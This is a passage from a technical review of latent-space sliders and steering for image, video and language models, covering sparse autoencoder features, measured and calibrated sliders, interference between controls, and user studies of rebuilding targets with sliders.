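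In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on FLUX.1, an image generator with 12 billion weights. At first, more than 99% of the features were dead, or almost never active. The activations vary mostly along a few dozen directions, so a small number of features can reconstruct them fairly well. Rescaling the activations to give every principal component the same variance reduced the share of dead features to under 30%.

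Because x̂ is a sum, raising feature i by α adds αdᵢ to x̂. One can therefore edit an image by adding αdᵢ to the activations in the chosen part of the image and running the rest of the network. Unlike Concept Sliders, this method leaves the model's weights unchanged. W determines when a feature is active but plays no part in the edit. People usually name a feature after the images that activate it, which depend on W, but the effect of the edit depends on how the later layers process dᵢ.

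Shabalin and colleagues found that editing an image with a feature often produced results that matched the pictures that activated the feature, but only if the prompt was related to it. A feature for anime style changed the image for the prompt "A cartoon" but had no effect on a prompt like "A person". Adding the feature's direction at every generation step caused visible flaws, so they added it only in the first five of seven steps. Subtracting a direction removed only small details. They judged these effects from example images.

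The timing of an edit matters because a diffusion model runs the same layers many times, and a feature that is active late may only be carrying forward something an earlier step had settled. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) found that in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a linear prediction from the previous sampled step explained 67% of the variance in the later activations. They trained a sparse autoencoder on what the prediction missed, so each feature mainly reflects the step at which its content enters the image. When they switched the prompt partway through generation, they could tell from the features that changed most when the switch had happened.

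### D-Scope

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary may hold tens of thousands of features, so a user needs a way to find the right one. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) choose it by the image patches that activate it. They trained 150 sparse autoencoders on two one-step image generators, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, using five layers of each generator, three types of autoencoder and five ways of preparing the activations.

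The method has three stages:

1. For each feature, it finds the patch that activates the feature most in each of many generated images. It drops features with fewer than 64 such images and keeps the 64 strongest patches for the rest. SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP, encodes the patches, and their average, weighted by activation, represents the feature.
2. The user types a description, such as "red dress", and the method picks the feature whose average is closest to the text's code. This direct search may return a feature for dresses instead of redness. A contrastive search first subtracts the code for "dress".
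3. The method generates the image again from the same prompt and noise, adding the feature's direction only at the positions that a segmentation model has marked as the dress.

At denoising step t, the edit to the activations h at position p is

hₜ,ₚ′ = hₜ,ₚ + Mₚ ρ R(t) û

Here Mₚ is 1 inside the marked region and 0 outside it, û is the feature's decoder direction scaled to length one, and R(t) is the typical size of the activations at that step. The slider value ρ is therefore a fraction of that size.

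The test covered 100 target concepts with ten scenes each, for 1,000 cases. The concepts were colours, materials, textures, local appearances and local shapes or states. Some prompts left the attribute open, and others specified a conflicting one. The researchers used SigLIP 2 to measure how much closer the marked region came to the description, and they also measured how much the rest of the image changed. For comparison, they built a direction using information a user would not have. They generated a second image from a prompt describing the wanted result and took the difference between the two images' activations.

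The gains in SigLIP 2 similarity, multiplied by 1,000, are averages over 15 dictionaries from the middle layer, except in the last column. The third generator is SANA-Sprint's teacher, a slower model, tested with SANA-Sprint's dictionaries.

| Generator | Direction from target images | One feature, direct search | One feature, contrastive search | Best dictionary, contrastive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
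| SANA-Sprint | 38.8 | 21.8 | 30.6 | 33.4 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 29.0 | 17.9 | 19.9 | 22.6 |
| SANA teacher | 34.8 | 19.8 | 28.4 | 30.0 |

With the best dictionary, one feature achieved 86%, 78% and 86% of the gain from the target images. Contrastive search beat direct search for every dictionary on all three generators.

These figures show each feature at its best setting, because Xu and colleagues tried several strengths for each case and kept the one with the largest gain. A user with a single fixed strength would usually get a smaller gain, and too much strength can do harm. In one example, doubling ρ from 0.15 to 0.30 gave no further gain and nearly doubled the change outside the marked region. Xu and colleagues also used SigLIP 2 both to choose the features and to score the results, so the test could miss any mistakes SigLIP 2 makes about a description.

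A larger gain did not reliably come with less unwanted change outside the region. The best dictionaries changed the area outside it somewhat more than the direction from target images did on both SANA models (0.166 against 0.147 on SANA-Sprint), and slightly less on Nitro.

Good reconstruction also did not reliably mean that a dictionary contained usable features. One autoencoder explained 99.97% of the variance in its input, yet only 1.5% of its features were active in a sample of 256,000 training tokens. Only 0.5% of the features the researchers sampled had enough activating patches to enter the search. Centring the activations before training made 1.8 to 4.4 times as many features searchable in two of the three types of autoencoder, and improved the gain in 22 of 24 comparisons. The third type, TopK, already had more than 12,000 searchable features without centring, and adding more did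 not consistently help.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

D-Scope assumes that the pictures that activate a feature indicate what it will do to an image. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested the corresponding assumption for language models more directly, by scoring methods separately on detecting a concept in text and on steering a model to write about it. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two layers in each of two versions of Gemma 2, Google's family of open models.

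The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
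|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by detection on labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept and among the worst for steering. Choosing a sparse autoencoder's feature by how well it detected the concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. Prompting was by far the best way to steer.

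The difference-in-means method subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. The disc example suggests one reason why this method steered better than the probe. If size and position are independent, subtracting the average anchored code of discs on the left from that of discs on the right gives a change in c₂ alone, which is the slider that the probe for position did not provide.

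Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately for each feature. They first applied the matrix that turns the model's final activations into word scores to the feature's decoder direction, which gave a list of the 20 tokens (words or word fragments) that the feature should make most likely. The *input score* is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the *output score*, they amplified the feature while the model read the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measured how probable and how highly ranked the best token on the list became.

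Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the network mostly detected words, and those in the last third mostly produced them. One early feature responded strongly to "primary" but had an output score near zero. Turning it up high made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A late feature had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and at a suitable strength it made the model write fluent sentences about hair. The few features that scored highly on both tended to produce words that commonly accompany the concept. A feature for "contact", for instance, made the model repeat "lenses".

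Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 roughly doubled the number of listed tokens in the generated text, from about 0.5–0.6 per text to 1.1–1.4. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The test is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens.

AxBench provides a more independent check. With the strictest filter that Arad and colleagues applied there, the steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer (1.9-fold) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another (1.2-fold). They report a nearly threefold improvement because they compare their filtered scores with those published by Wu and colleagues, which were lower than Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered results. The filtered averages also exclude every concept whose feature failed the filter, so some of the gain comes from dropping hard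 concepts.

Later work also suggests that the main problem is how features are selected. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose and labelled features with a supervised procedure and scored close to LoRA fine-tuning on AxBench. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are not the best set for steering it. A sparse autoencoder may split a concept across several features, and including those that resemble the probe's direction can help.

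### Possible causes

The generator's output may not depend on the part of the code that the slider changes. This can happen even when reconstruction is excellent, if the code holds the same information twice. Suppose a disc's code records the size, the position and a second copy of the size. A decoder that uses only the copy rebuilds every disc perfectly, and changing the first size value does nothing. Such duplication could explain why the AR-VAE's scale slider had no effect, but Pati and Lerch did not test this explanation.

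Duplicated information occurs in real models. In the three music models that Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues probed, tempo belongs in the structure code, but a probe predicted it better when it could also use the timbre code. They did not generate music from altered codes, so it is unclear which copy the decoders use. The direct test is to change or corrupt one part of the code and see whether the output changes. Ganguli and colleagues tested their galaxy model this way by adding noise, and the output score measures this effect for single features in a language model.

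The edit may also leave the region that the generator was trained on, even if each number stays within its usual range. Suppose the discs' size and position have a correlation of 0.8. A disc that is 1.5 standard deviations larger than average and 1.5 to the left of the centre is ordinary in size and in position, but it is 4.7 standard deviations from the mean along the direction in which discs get larger as they move left. Attributes with a few separate values can cause a similar problem, because the encoder may place them in clusters and leave gaps that a slider must cross.

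Several experiments bear on this cause, though none isolates it. In the melody experiment, the method with the most invalid outputs also had the worst control, but the experiment compared only three methods. The AR-VAE's codes for scale were also not centred on zero, where the prior is densest. *On the Joint Minimization of Regularization Loss Functions* (2025) explains how this can happen. A penalty that ties a code to an attribute can pull the code's distribution away from the prior, while a stronger penalty for departing from the prior weakens the tie. Even the AR-VAE's looser penalty needs careful balancing. In AxBench, stronger steering reduced how well responses followed the instruction for every method, as expected if larger edits push activations further from normal. But larger edits also change the text more, and these experiments did not separate the two effects.

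Finally, the feature may react to something that merely accompanies the property, as the feature for "primary" did. Arad and colleagues tested this most directly, by amplifying each feature and measuring what the model produced. The evidence for image generators is thinner. Xu and colleagues suggest that D-Scope's edits spill outside the marked region because D-Scope selects features by what activates them, whereas the spill depends on what the decoder direction adds to the model. They did not test this explanation by selecting features for their effect on images.

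## Making a control predictable and selective

A person moving a slider sees only the output, so recent work judges controls there instead of in the code. A slider that makes a face older needs several properties:

- *Range*: the two ends should differ enough to be useful. A slider that stops at 70 has less range than one that reaches 100.
- *Monotone response*: each step to the right should make the face look older, preferably by a similar amount.
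- *Selectivity*: age should change much more than hair length or lighting.
- *Preserved content*: the picture should still show the same person in the same place.
- *Comparable units*: moving the age slider halfway should change the picture about as much as moving the smile slider halfway.
- *Stability in combination*: the age slider should still work after someone moves the smile slider.

A slider that does nothing can score well on some of these. *FreeSliders* measures preserved content as the average perceptual distance between each edited image and the original, which is zero if nothing changes. It therefore also measures range, using the CLIP similarity a between an image and two opposite prompts, such as c₊ for "old" and c₋ for "young":

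range = ½[a(x_max, c₊) − a(x_min, c₊)] + ½[a(x_min, c₋) − a(x_max, c₋)]

Here x_max and x_min are the images at the two ends of the slider. Tests of monotone response also need care. Endo, Hao and Sumi (2026), in *FlowSlider*, count a step as monotone if neither the match with the target prompt nor the distance from the original image falls. A slider that changes nothing passes this test at every step. Zarei and colleagues avoid this problem by having two language models compare neighbouring images and counting a tie as a failure.

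### Defining a slider by a measurement

Concept Sliders and most of their successors learn from prompts, and nothing in that training fixes how much the image should change at a given slider value. Chen, Wei and Yin (2026), in *Measured Sliders*, start from the amount of change. They use only properties that a formula can compute from the pixels. If R, G and B are a pixel's red, green and blue values and Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B is its lightness, three of the formulas are:

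lighting direction = average Y of the right half − average Y of the left half

warmth = average of (R − B)

contrast = standard deviation of Y

Similar formulas measure brightness, saturation and tint (red and blue relative to green). All are smooth enough, some after a small adjustment, for the training algorithm to calculate which change in the weights would raise the measurement.

The image generators they used, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and FLUX.1, work on compressed codes, and decoding a full image at every training step would be slow. Training therefore uses a small, rough preview that a linear formula computes from the code. A preview may lose the property that the slider is supposed to control, so Chen, Wei and Yin check for this before training. For each property they calculate

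ratio = s / ε

where ε is the typical error of the preview's measurement and s is the property's natural range, the distance from the 5th to the 95th percentile among ordinary decoded images. They keep a property if the ratio is above 1. Five properties had ratios between 2.82 and 9.13, and all five gave working sliders. Sharpness had a ratio of 0.42, and its slider tended to run backwards, plausibly because a small preview holds little fine detail. With only one failure, the evidence for the cut-off is thin. Any threshold between 0.42 and 2.82 would have sorted these six properties in the same way.

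Each slider is a low-rank weight change, and one training run produces all the sliders for a checkpoint. Each update picks one slider k and a random value α, positive or negative, and compares the previews with and without it. If ΔMⱼ is the change in measurement j, the main loss is

((ΔMₖ − αmₖ)/νₖ)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ (ΔMⱼ/νⱼ)²

The constant mₖ sets how far property k should move per unit of the slider, and the constants ν put the measurements on a common scale. The left-hand term is smallest when the target property moves by exactly the requested amount. The sum penalizes movement in every other measured property. Including the sum reduced the largest unwanted change by 53% on SDXL and 59% on FLUX.1, with a similar effect on the target.

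This loss protects only the properties that have formulas, so a slider could satisfy it and still replace the subject. On SDXL, Chen, Wei and Yin therefore added a term that keeps the edit close to a direction derived from text. Without that term, the average similarity of DINO codes between images in a sweep fell from 0.875 to 0.783.

Sliders need calibration after training because the same raw value can produce a strong effect with one slider and almost none with another. Chen, Wei and Yin run each slider through a series of increasing values on four sets of prompts and seeds and measure the decoded images. They set the end of the slider at the value where the property has moved by 0.6 of its natural range. The strongest slider's endpoint effect was 63.2 times the weakest's before calibration and 2.2 times afterwards, on prompts not used for calibration. The procedure measures only positive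 values, and because it sets only the endpoint, it does not guarantee that the halfway point gives half the effect.

### Effect, drift and selectivity

Chen, Wei and Yin score a slider by moving it through its settings and recording how far each measurement travels. If Δⱼ is the distance between the highest and lowest value of measurement j and sⱼ is its natural range, then

effect = Δₖ / sₖ  drift = largest Δⱼ / sⱼ among the other properties

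selectivity = average effect / average drift

Over 553 prompts, the lighting slider on SDXL moved the lighting by an average of about 15% of its natural range (an effect of 0.153) and the most disturbed other property by about 9% of its own (a drift of 0.087), for a selectivity of 0.153/0.087 = 1.76. A Concept Slider for lighting had an effect of 0.039 and a drift of 0.085, so it changed another property about twice as much as it changed the lighting.

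A cleaner experiment on FLUX.1 compared two lighting sliders with the same architecture, data and number of updates. One learned from differences between text prompts and the other from the measurement. The text slider produced monotone sweeps 9.6% of the time, and the measurement slider did so 99.8% of the time. A sweep counted as monotone if the rank correlation between setting and measurement was above 0.8, which with five settings allows one neighbouring pair to be in the wrong order.

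Text can still be useful for this purpose. On FLUX.1, FreeSliders, which also works from prompts, got 98.2% monotone sweeps and a selectivity of 2.99, against 3.36 for the measured slider. On SDXL, only 26.2% of its sweeps were monotone, compared with 98.9% for the measured slider. The measured approach was more dependable across the two models, but some of the gap on FLUX.1 comes from the particular text-based training that Chen, Wei and Yin used for comparison.

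The measured slider on FLUX.1 also changed the picture more than the text slider did, with a DINO similarity of 0.792 compared with 0.992. The text slider scored so high because it barely moved anything. The measured slider moved the lighting by about three times the natural range of SDXL images, and such strong side lighting would alter a picture's appearance even if the subject stayed the same. The scores do not separate this effect from unwanted changes to the subject.

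Chen, Wei and Yin also trained five appearance sliders together and tested them on six new prompts with two seeds each. These are the selectivity scores:

| Property | Measured Sliders | FreeSliders | Concept Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 4.62 | 1.41 | 0.47 |
| Saturation | 0.97 | 1.47 | 1.19 |
| Warmth | 1.79 | 1.61 | 0.81 |
| Contrast | 3.76 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Tint | 1.79 | 2.14 | 0.55 |
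| Average | 2.59 | 1.50 | 0.76 |

The best baseline average was 1.50. Most of the advantage comes from brightness and contrast, and the saturation slider disturbed another property slightly more than it changed saturation. The formulas may partly cause this disturbance. In a picture dominated by orange, stronger colours raise R − B, so warmth rises with saturation unless other colours compensate. The baselines were also at a disadvantage because they never trained on the measurements used to score them.

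Chen, Wei and Yin moved two or three of the five sliders at once, in every combination of directions. All the requested properties moved the right way in 96.7% of pairs and 86.1% of triples. If each slider failed independently at the rate the pairs imply, about 95% of triples would have succeeded, so interference grows as more sliders move. Under a stricter test, which also set limits on the size of each effect, error, drift and loss of similarity, 45.2% of pairs and 15.1% of triples passed. A user can therefore usually rely on the direction of a combined edit but not on its size.

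Age and artistic style have no such pixel formula. A classifier could replace the formula, but the slider would then learn whatever the classifier associates with age. Measured Sliders have the greatest advantage for properties that ordinary photo-editing software can already adjust, although such software cannot easily relight a scene.

### Saturation and uneven steps

Even a well-ordered slider can produce most of its change in only part of its range. Suppose an age slider with settings 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 produces apparent ages of 30, 32, 55, 68 and 70. Most of the change happens between 2 and 6, and the effect is close to saturation by 6. If age changes linearly between these points, settings of about 0, 2.7, 3.6, 4.8 and 8 would give even ten-year steps.

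*FreeSliders* automates this adjustment. It generates images at settings from 0 to 16 in each direction and divides each image's CLIP score for the concept by its perceptual distance from the original. The division is needed because CLIP sometimes gives badly damaged images high scores. The largest setting at which this ratio stays above a chosen level becomes the end of the slider. The method then fits a smooth curve to the CLIP scores and respaces the settings so that equal steps change the score by roughly equal amounts.

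The evaluation combines range, preservation and smoothness in one score:

overall = range/(1 + distance) + (1 − unevenness)

Here distance is the average perceptual distance from the original, and unevenness is the standard deviation of the steps in CLIP score. Respacing raised the overall score for images from 3.04 to 3.56 for FreeSliders and from 2.26 to 3.11 for Concept Sliders. For sound, it raised the score from 1.83 to 2.58 for FreeSliders and from 1.82 to 2.20 for Concept Sliders. The largest of these gains is about 41%, although the paper describes them as nearly twofold. Respacing needs 390 generated samples per concept and took 31 minutes, compared with 22 minutes to train a Concept Slider. That is reasonable for a slider that many people will reuse but slow for a single edit.

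Settings beyond the normal range cause a different problem. Endo and colleagues studied FlowEdit, a method that edits a photograph by steering a flow model from a source prompt to a target prompt. Multiplying the whole edit by a strength s often produced ringing and over-sharpened edges. They traced this to two parts of the edit that need different treatment:

edit = V_fid + s · V_steer

V_steer is the change in the model's prediction when only the prompt changes. V_fid is the change when only the image changes, and it keeps the result close to the original. Naive scaling multiplies V_fid as well as V_steer, along with small errors that would otherwise nearly cancel. On 250 images, with strengths from 1 to 5, scaling only V_steer raised the share of monotone steps from 37% to 83% and cut the perceptual distance from the original from 0.423 to 0.090. This method requires no training, but each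 step needs three model predictions instead of two.

Respacing cannot help if the image jumps from one state to another, because no setting produces the states in between. Zarei and colleagues found such jumps in SliderEdit, a method that trains a weight change to cancel an editing instruction. At slider value 0 the model carries out the instruction in full, and at 1 it should leave the image unchanged. Training covers only these two values, so nothing constrains the values in between.

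Their new version, SliderEdit++, adds a penalty for uneven progress. At each update, training picks two random slider values α₁ and α₂ and their midpoint αₘ, and minimises

‖v(αₘ) − ½(v(α₁) + v(α₂))‖²

where v(α) is the model's prediction at that setting. A similar penalty applies to DINOv2 codes of the estimated finished picture, because a small difference in the prediction can produce a visible jump. Another keeps the weight changes from amplifying any input too strongly, so the network is less likely to behave like a switch.

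To test this, Zarei and colleagues built SlideBench, a set of 285 edits ranging from lighting and camera angle to facial features. For the monotone score, language models judged whether each image showed a stronger edit than the one before. The evenness score used the distances between neighbouring images, weighted by how strongly the last image showed the edit. With the same base model, the penalties raised the monotone score from 0.72 to 0.78 and the evenness score from 0.73 to 0.84. The reported 18.5% improvement over the strongest competitor is larger partly because that comparison also involves different base models. Even with all the penalties, about one step in five did not look stronger to the judges.

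### Interference between sliders

When sliders are trained separately, the result can depend on the order in which a user applies them. *CompSlider* (Zhu, Duarte et al., 2025) shows that applying a Concept Slider for smiling before one for age gives a young person with a closed smile, while the reverse order gives an open smile. The paper attributes this to the training images, in which some combinations of age and expression are more common than others.

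CompSlider trains 16 sliders together. The base model can use the CLIP code of an example picture to guide generation. Instead of taking this code from a picture, CompSlider generates it with a small diffusion model, using the text and all the slider values at once. Classifiers label about three million training images with slider values, so training doesn't require pictures of the same person with different attributes.

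To break the correlations in those images, training also uses random combinations of slider values. These have no matching images to reconstruct, so an extra network instead receives the codes for the real and the random combination and is trained to predict how much each slider value differs between them. This disentanglement loss forces the codes to record unusual combinations, but it measures only whether the extra network can read the values. The codes could in principle carry the values in a form that the image generator ignores, so the sliders still have to be tested on generated images.

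In the main test, a face-analysis program not used in training scored images made with five sliders for emotions and age. An image counted as entangled if moving one slider changed the score for another attribute. The rate was 14.04% for CompSlider, 27.22% for Concept Sliders and 24.31% for Prompt Sliders. Each method used its own base model, which may explain part of the gap.

The ablations are easier to interpret because they keep the base model fixed:

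| Training | Entangled | Same person recognised | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion loss only | 36.68% | 63.21% | 42.06% |
| With disentanglement loss | 19.87% | 49.29% | 63.27% |
| With structure loss as well | 14.04% | 90.95% | 59.02% |

The disentanglement loss separated the attributes and widened the range, but the edited face was less often recognizable as the same person. The structure loss fixed this by keeping the codes for nearby slider values close together. Applying it to values further apart (up to 0.5 instead of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1) raised recognition to 96.44% but cut the range to 25.50%. Whoever trains the sliders therefore has to balance preserving content against widening the range. Users cannot add a new attribute without more training, and if a picture contains two people, a slider changes both.

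SliderEdit++ treats interference as an overlap between directions. When an instruction has several parts, such as "add makeup and turn the hair blue", each part has its own slider. Training computes how each slider alone shifts the model's prediction, δₐ and δ_b, and penalizes the absolute value of the cosine between the two shifts, which is zero when they are at right angles. In the multi-slider test, the overall score rose from 0.71 to 0.88. That score combines order, evenness and separation, and the smoothness penalties were also new, so the gain can't be attributed to the cosine penalty alone.

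### Video

Sliders for video must also keep the edit steady from frame to frame, and users may want to control movement as well as appearance. Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2026), in *TokenDial*, work with a video generator that represents a clip as tokens, each covering a small patch of the picture for a short time. After each layer k, they add the same learned direction to every token:

t′ᵢ = tᵢ + sᵢΔ⁽ᵏ⁾

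The mask value sᵢ, between 0 and 1, determines where and when the edit applies. For example, a mask could brighten an aurora only towards the end of a clip. The generator's weights stay fixed.

To control appearance, training aligns the change in the clip's code, computed by a video-understanding model, with the difference between two prompts such as "hot" and "cold". To control movement, it estimates the motion between frames and pushes the clip towards its current motion multiplied by a constant. A fixed reference clip would be a poor target because a faster runner soon ends up in a different place from the original one.

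The test covered 12 subjects, such as people, campfires and ink in water, with five attributes each. For each of the 60 pairs, Liu and colleagues generated 16 clips at five strengths from the same prompts and seeds. They scored progressive change with the measures from *FreeSliders* and with the share of consecutive steps in which the CLIP score moved in the intended direction. TokenDial got 0.573 on that share, and the other methods got between 0.501 and 0.567. A slider whose score moved at random would get about 0.5, so these results are only weak evidence that any of the sliders is monotone, perhaps because CLIP scores are too noisy for small steps.

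The overall score is flawed in this setting too, because it can reward a slider that barely changes the clip. TokenDial came first with 0.982, but Text Slider, whose range was only 0.004, scored 0.742, ahead of SliderSpace, which scored 0.645 with a range of 0.451. The ranges in this test are less than a fifth as large as those for *FreeSliders* on images, so the smoothness term dominates, and a slider with almost no effect scores very high on smoothness.

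The human study is better evidence. Its 212 participants watched clips edited with 32 appearance sliders and 32 motion sliders at increasing strengths, and rated edit quality, content preservation and continuity. For motion, TokenDial had the highest ratings for edit quality and still preserved content well, while the other methods changed the movement too little or made the clip less coherent.

### Side effects that come from the data

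Liu and colleagues' slider for "older" also made people heavier, because the video-understanding model associates the two. They removed the associated direction from the training target, and the new slider changed age with much less effect on body shape. They warn that this may not work for simpler properties such as colour, which can be harder to separate from other visual factors.

In a face generator, Shen and colleagues found a cosine of 0.38 between the latent directions for age and glasses, and a correlation of 0.35 between the two attributes in the generated faces. The generator had learned to give older faces glasses more often. *A comprehensive survey on semantic facial attribute editing using generative adversarial networks* (2022) traces such links to either biology or biases in the training images, and concludes that the ideal model would still let users change every attribute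 independently.

Keeping glasses independent of age is sensible, because someone ageing a portrait may not want them, and a person of any age can take them off, so the result looks natural either way. Independent control can also be useful for features that usually change together. Kirchner, Gudi and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation*, wanted pictures of faces in which individual muscle movements vary separately, to train software to recognise those movements. Natural expressions combine them. For example, raising the inner eyebrow usually raises the outer one as well.

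To correct for related muscle movements, they included those movements' labels in the linear model for the target movement, so that it was less likely to treat them as signs of the target. They left out labels for effects of the movement, such as looking surprised, because including an effect can create a false link between its causes. To correct for glasses, they projected the unwanted direction out of the edit, as Shen and colleagues had done. Since projection can weaken the intended edit, they chose what to project out by trial and error. The average correlation between movements fell from 0.16 in the real photographs to 0.09 in the generated ones.

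Removing a side effect is a mistake when the change would normally cause it. If a slider ages a face from 30 to 80 without changing the hair or skin, the result is implausible. Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, argue that ageing should affect hair colour, because age causes greying, but should leave gender alone even if most of the older people in the dataset are men. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) likewise distinguishes edits that change one attribute from edits that propagate the change to related ones. The selectivity scores above do not make this distinction, so they would count grey hair on an older face as interference if hair colour were among the measured attributes.

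Data alone cannot determine how much changing one feature should change the others. Pan and Bareinboim prove that labelled images almost never determine how a particular picture would have looked if one feature had been different, even when the causal relationships between the features are known. Suppose 20% of young people and 60% of old people have grey hair, and age is the only cause the two groups differ in. The probability that a young person without grey hair would have it when old depends on what happens to the people who are grey when young. If they all stay grey, another 40% of the population must turn grey, out of the 80% who were not, so the probability is one half. If they all lose their grey hair, the full 60% must come from that 80%, so the probability is three quarters. Both cases fit the data equally well. Knowing that hair rarely regains its colour rules out the higher figure,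 but that knowledge comes from outside the dataset. Pan and Bareinboim's method therefore lets the user name the features that must stay the same and keeps the remaining changes within the limits that the data and the causal relationships allow.

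## How people use latent controls

Software can measure a slider's range, selectivity and monotone response, but these measurements don't show whether a person can use the slider to get the result they want. Few studies have tested this with people. In most of those, participants used a set of sliders to try to recreate a given picture.

### Rebuilding a target

The disc example shows why this can be hard. Suppose a user starts from the average disc, with a radius of 40 pixels and its centre at pixel 128, and has to match a disc with a radius of 50 and the same centre. With the aligned code, the user moves the size slider once. With the rotated code, the user may assume that b₁ controls size and b₂ controls position, and correct each property in turn. Raising b₁ until the radius is 50 moves the centre to 138. Lowering b₂ until the centre is back at 128 enlarges the radius to 60. Lowering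 b₁ until the radius is 50 again moves the centre to 118. Raising b₂ to recentre the disc shrinks the radius to 40, so after four moves the disc is back where it started. A user who notices that the sliders control the right and left edges needs only two moves.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses a matching task to measure how well people understand a model. A program draws two latent codes at random and shows the model's two outputs side by side, with a percentage for how closely they agree. The user moves sliders, one for each number in the code, until the first output matches the second closely enough. On artificial data, the threshold was 90% agreement, and users could skip a target after 30 seconds.

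They used two artificial datasets with five factors each. One was dSprites. The other, Sinelines, consists of curves that add a wave to a straight line:

xₜ = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅)

The factors are the line's slope and height and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase. For each dataset, people tried a VAE, a plain autoencoder and a generator controlled by the true factors, each with five sliders.

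For comparison, other participants did a guessing task based on earlier interpretability tests. They saw one output and judged whether a latent value in its code was low, medium or high, using example outputs for each level. Fifteen online workers did each task on each dataset, and every worker tried all three models. The table shows the average results and each model's DCI disentanglement score.

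| Data | Model | DCI | Targets rebuilt | Hidden level guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 75% | 75% |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 51% | 76% |
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 61% |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 83% | 65% |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 63% | 67% |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 81% |

The rebuilding task ranked the models in the expected order on both Sinelines and dSprites. The guessing task made the autoencoder look best on Sinelines and did not distinguish the VAE from the true factors on dSprites.

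Interviews with three pilot participants suggest why guessing failed. They could answer by comparing pictures, without working out what the number did. One of them formed hypotheses about the numbers at first, then dropped them as irrelevant to the answers. The autoencoder's examples on Sinelines varied so little within each level that matching them was sometimes trivial. Some questions about the true factors were nearly impossible, because a shape rotated by almost 360 degrees looks like one that has hardly turned, and a wave with almost no amplitude looks the same at any frequency. These ambiguities matter little in the rebuilding task, where any setting that reproduces the picture counts.

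The dSprites and Sinelines VAEs had the same DCI score of 0.40, but people found the dSprites VAE much harder to use. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated its difficulty at 6.2, close to the autoencoder's 6.9, and the Sinelines VAE's at 4.1, about the same as the true factors. A pilot participant noticed that two of the dSprites VAE's sliders moved the shape diagonally, and resorted to experimenting at random. In the Sinelines VAE, the line's slope and height each had its own slider.

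Handwritten digits have no known factors of variation to score a model against, but people can still try to rebuild them using its controls. Ross and colleagues assigned each of 105 workers one model. A digit counted as rebuilt at a 75% match, and workers could skip it after 45 seconds. They rebuilt 38% of the digits with the autoencoder, 40% with the VAE, 51% with InfoGAN and 62% with the β-TCVAE. They did best, at 73%, with a β-TCVAE that was also trained on the digits' labels and had a separate switch for choosing the digit. When that model had ten other sliders instead of five, they rebuilt 71%.

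The real gap on digits may have been larger than the one measured, because the analysis excluded workers who rebuilt none of the seven targets. This kept 88% of those who used the labelled model with ten sliders but only 42% of those who used the autoencoder with ten. However, the study ran 435 statistical tests, which called for a strict significance threshold. The difference between the two models in how far people's images were from the target over time met that threshold, but the difference in completion did not.

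A high completion score might also come partly from a generator's narrow range of images, which leaves less to search, and not only from understanding. This doesn't explain the labelled model's lead, since that model reproduced digits more accurately than the ordinary β-TCVAE and so probably covered a wider range.

Ten students thought aloud while rebuilding digits. When they understood the sliders, they knew which one to move and in which direction. With the autoencoder, they tended to move one slider until the agreement percentage peaked, then switch to another. One student found this took so little attention that they could have held a conversation while doing it. Eight of the ten complained that the percentage did not match how similar the digits looked to them.

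### The number of sliders, and previews

*GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022) kept the generator fixed and varied the interface. Its unnamed sliders controlled the leading GANSpace components of a StyleGAN2 face model. The interface left out the agreement percentage because some of Ross and colleagues' participants had watched it and ignored the sliders' meaning. In an online study, 138 people each rebuilt 14 faces, using 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10 sliders of two types, plain and filmstrip. Each filmstrip slider showed five small previews of the face at different settings, which updated whenever the user moved any slider.

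In the statistical model Dang and colleagues fitted to the results, each extra slider raised the number of actions by about 19%, the number of switches between sliders by about 27%, and the time per task by about 23 seconds. With more sliders, people produced final faces further from the target and found each slider harder to interpret. Dang and colleagues therefore recommend showing at most three to five sliders at once in software for the general public. They call this limit conservative, since sliders that are easier to understand should take less effort to use.

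The 19% figure comes from tasks in which people had to adjust every slider, because each target differed from the starting face along all of them. Someone who could ignore seven of ten sliders might do nearly as well as with three. The added sliders also controlled components with less variance, whose effects may be harder to see. Everyone did the tasks in order from fewest sliders to most, so practice should have helped with the larger sets and tiredness may have hurt.

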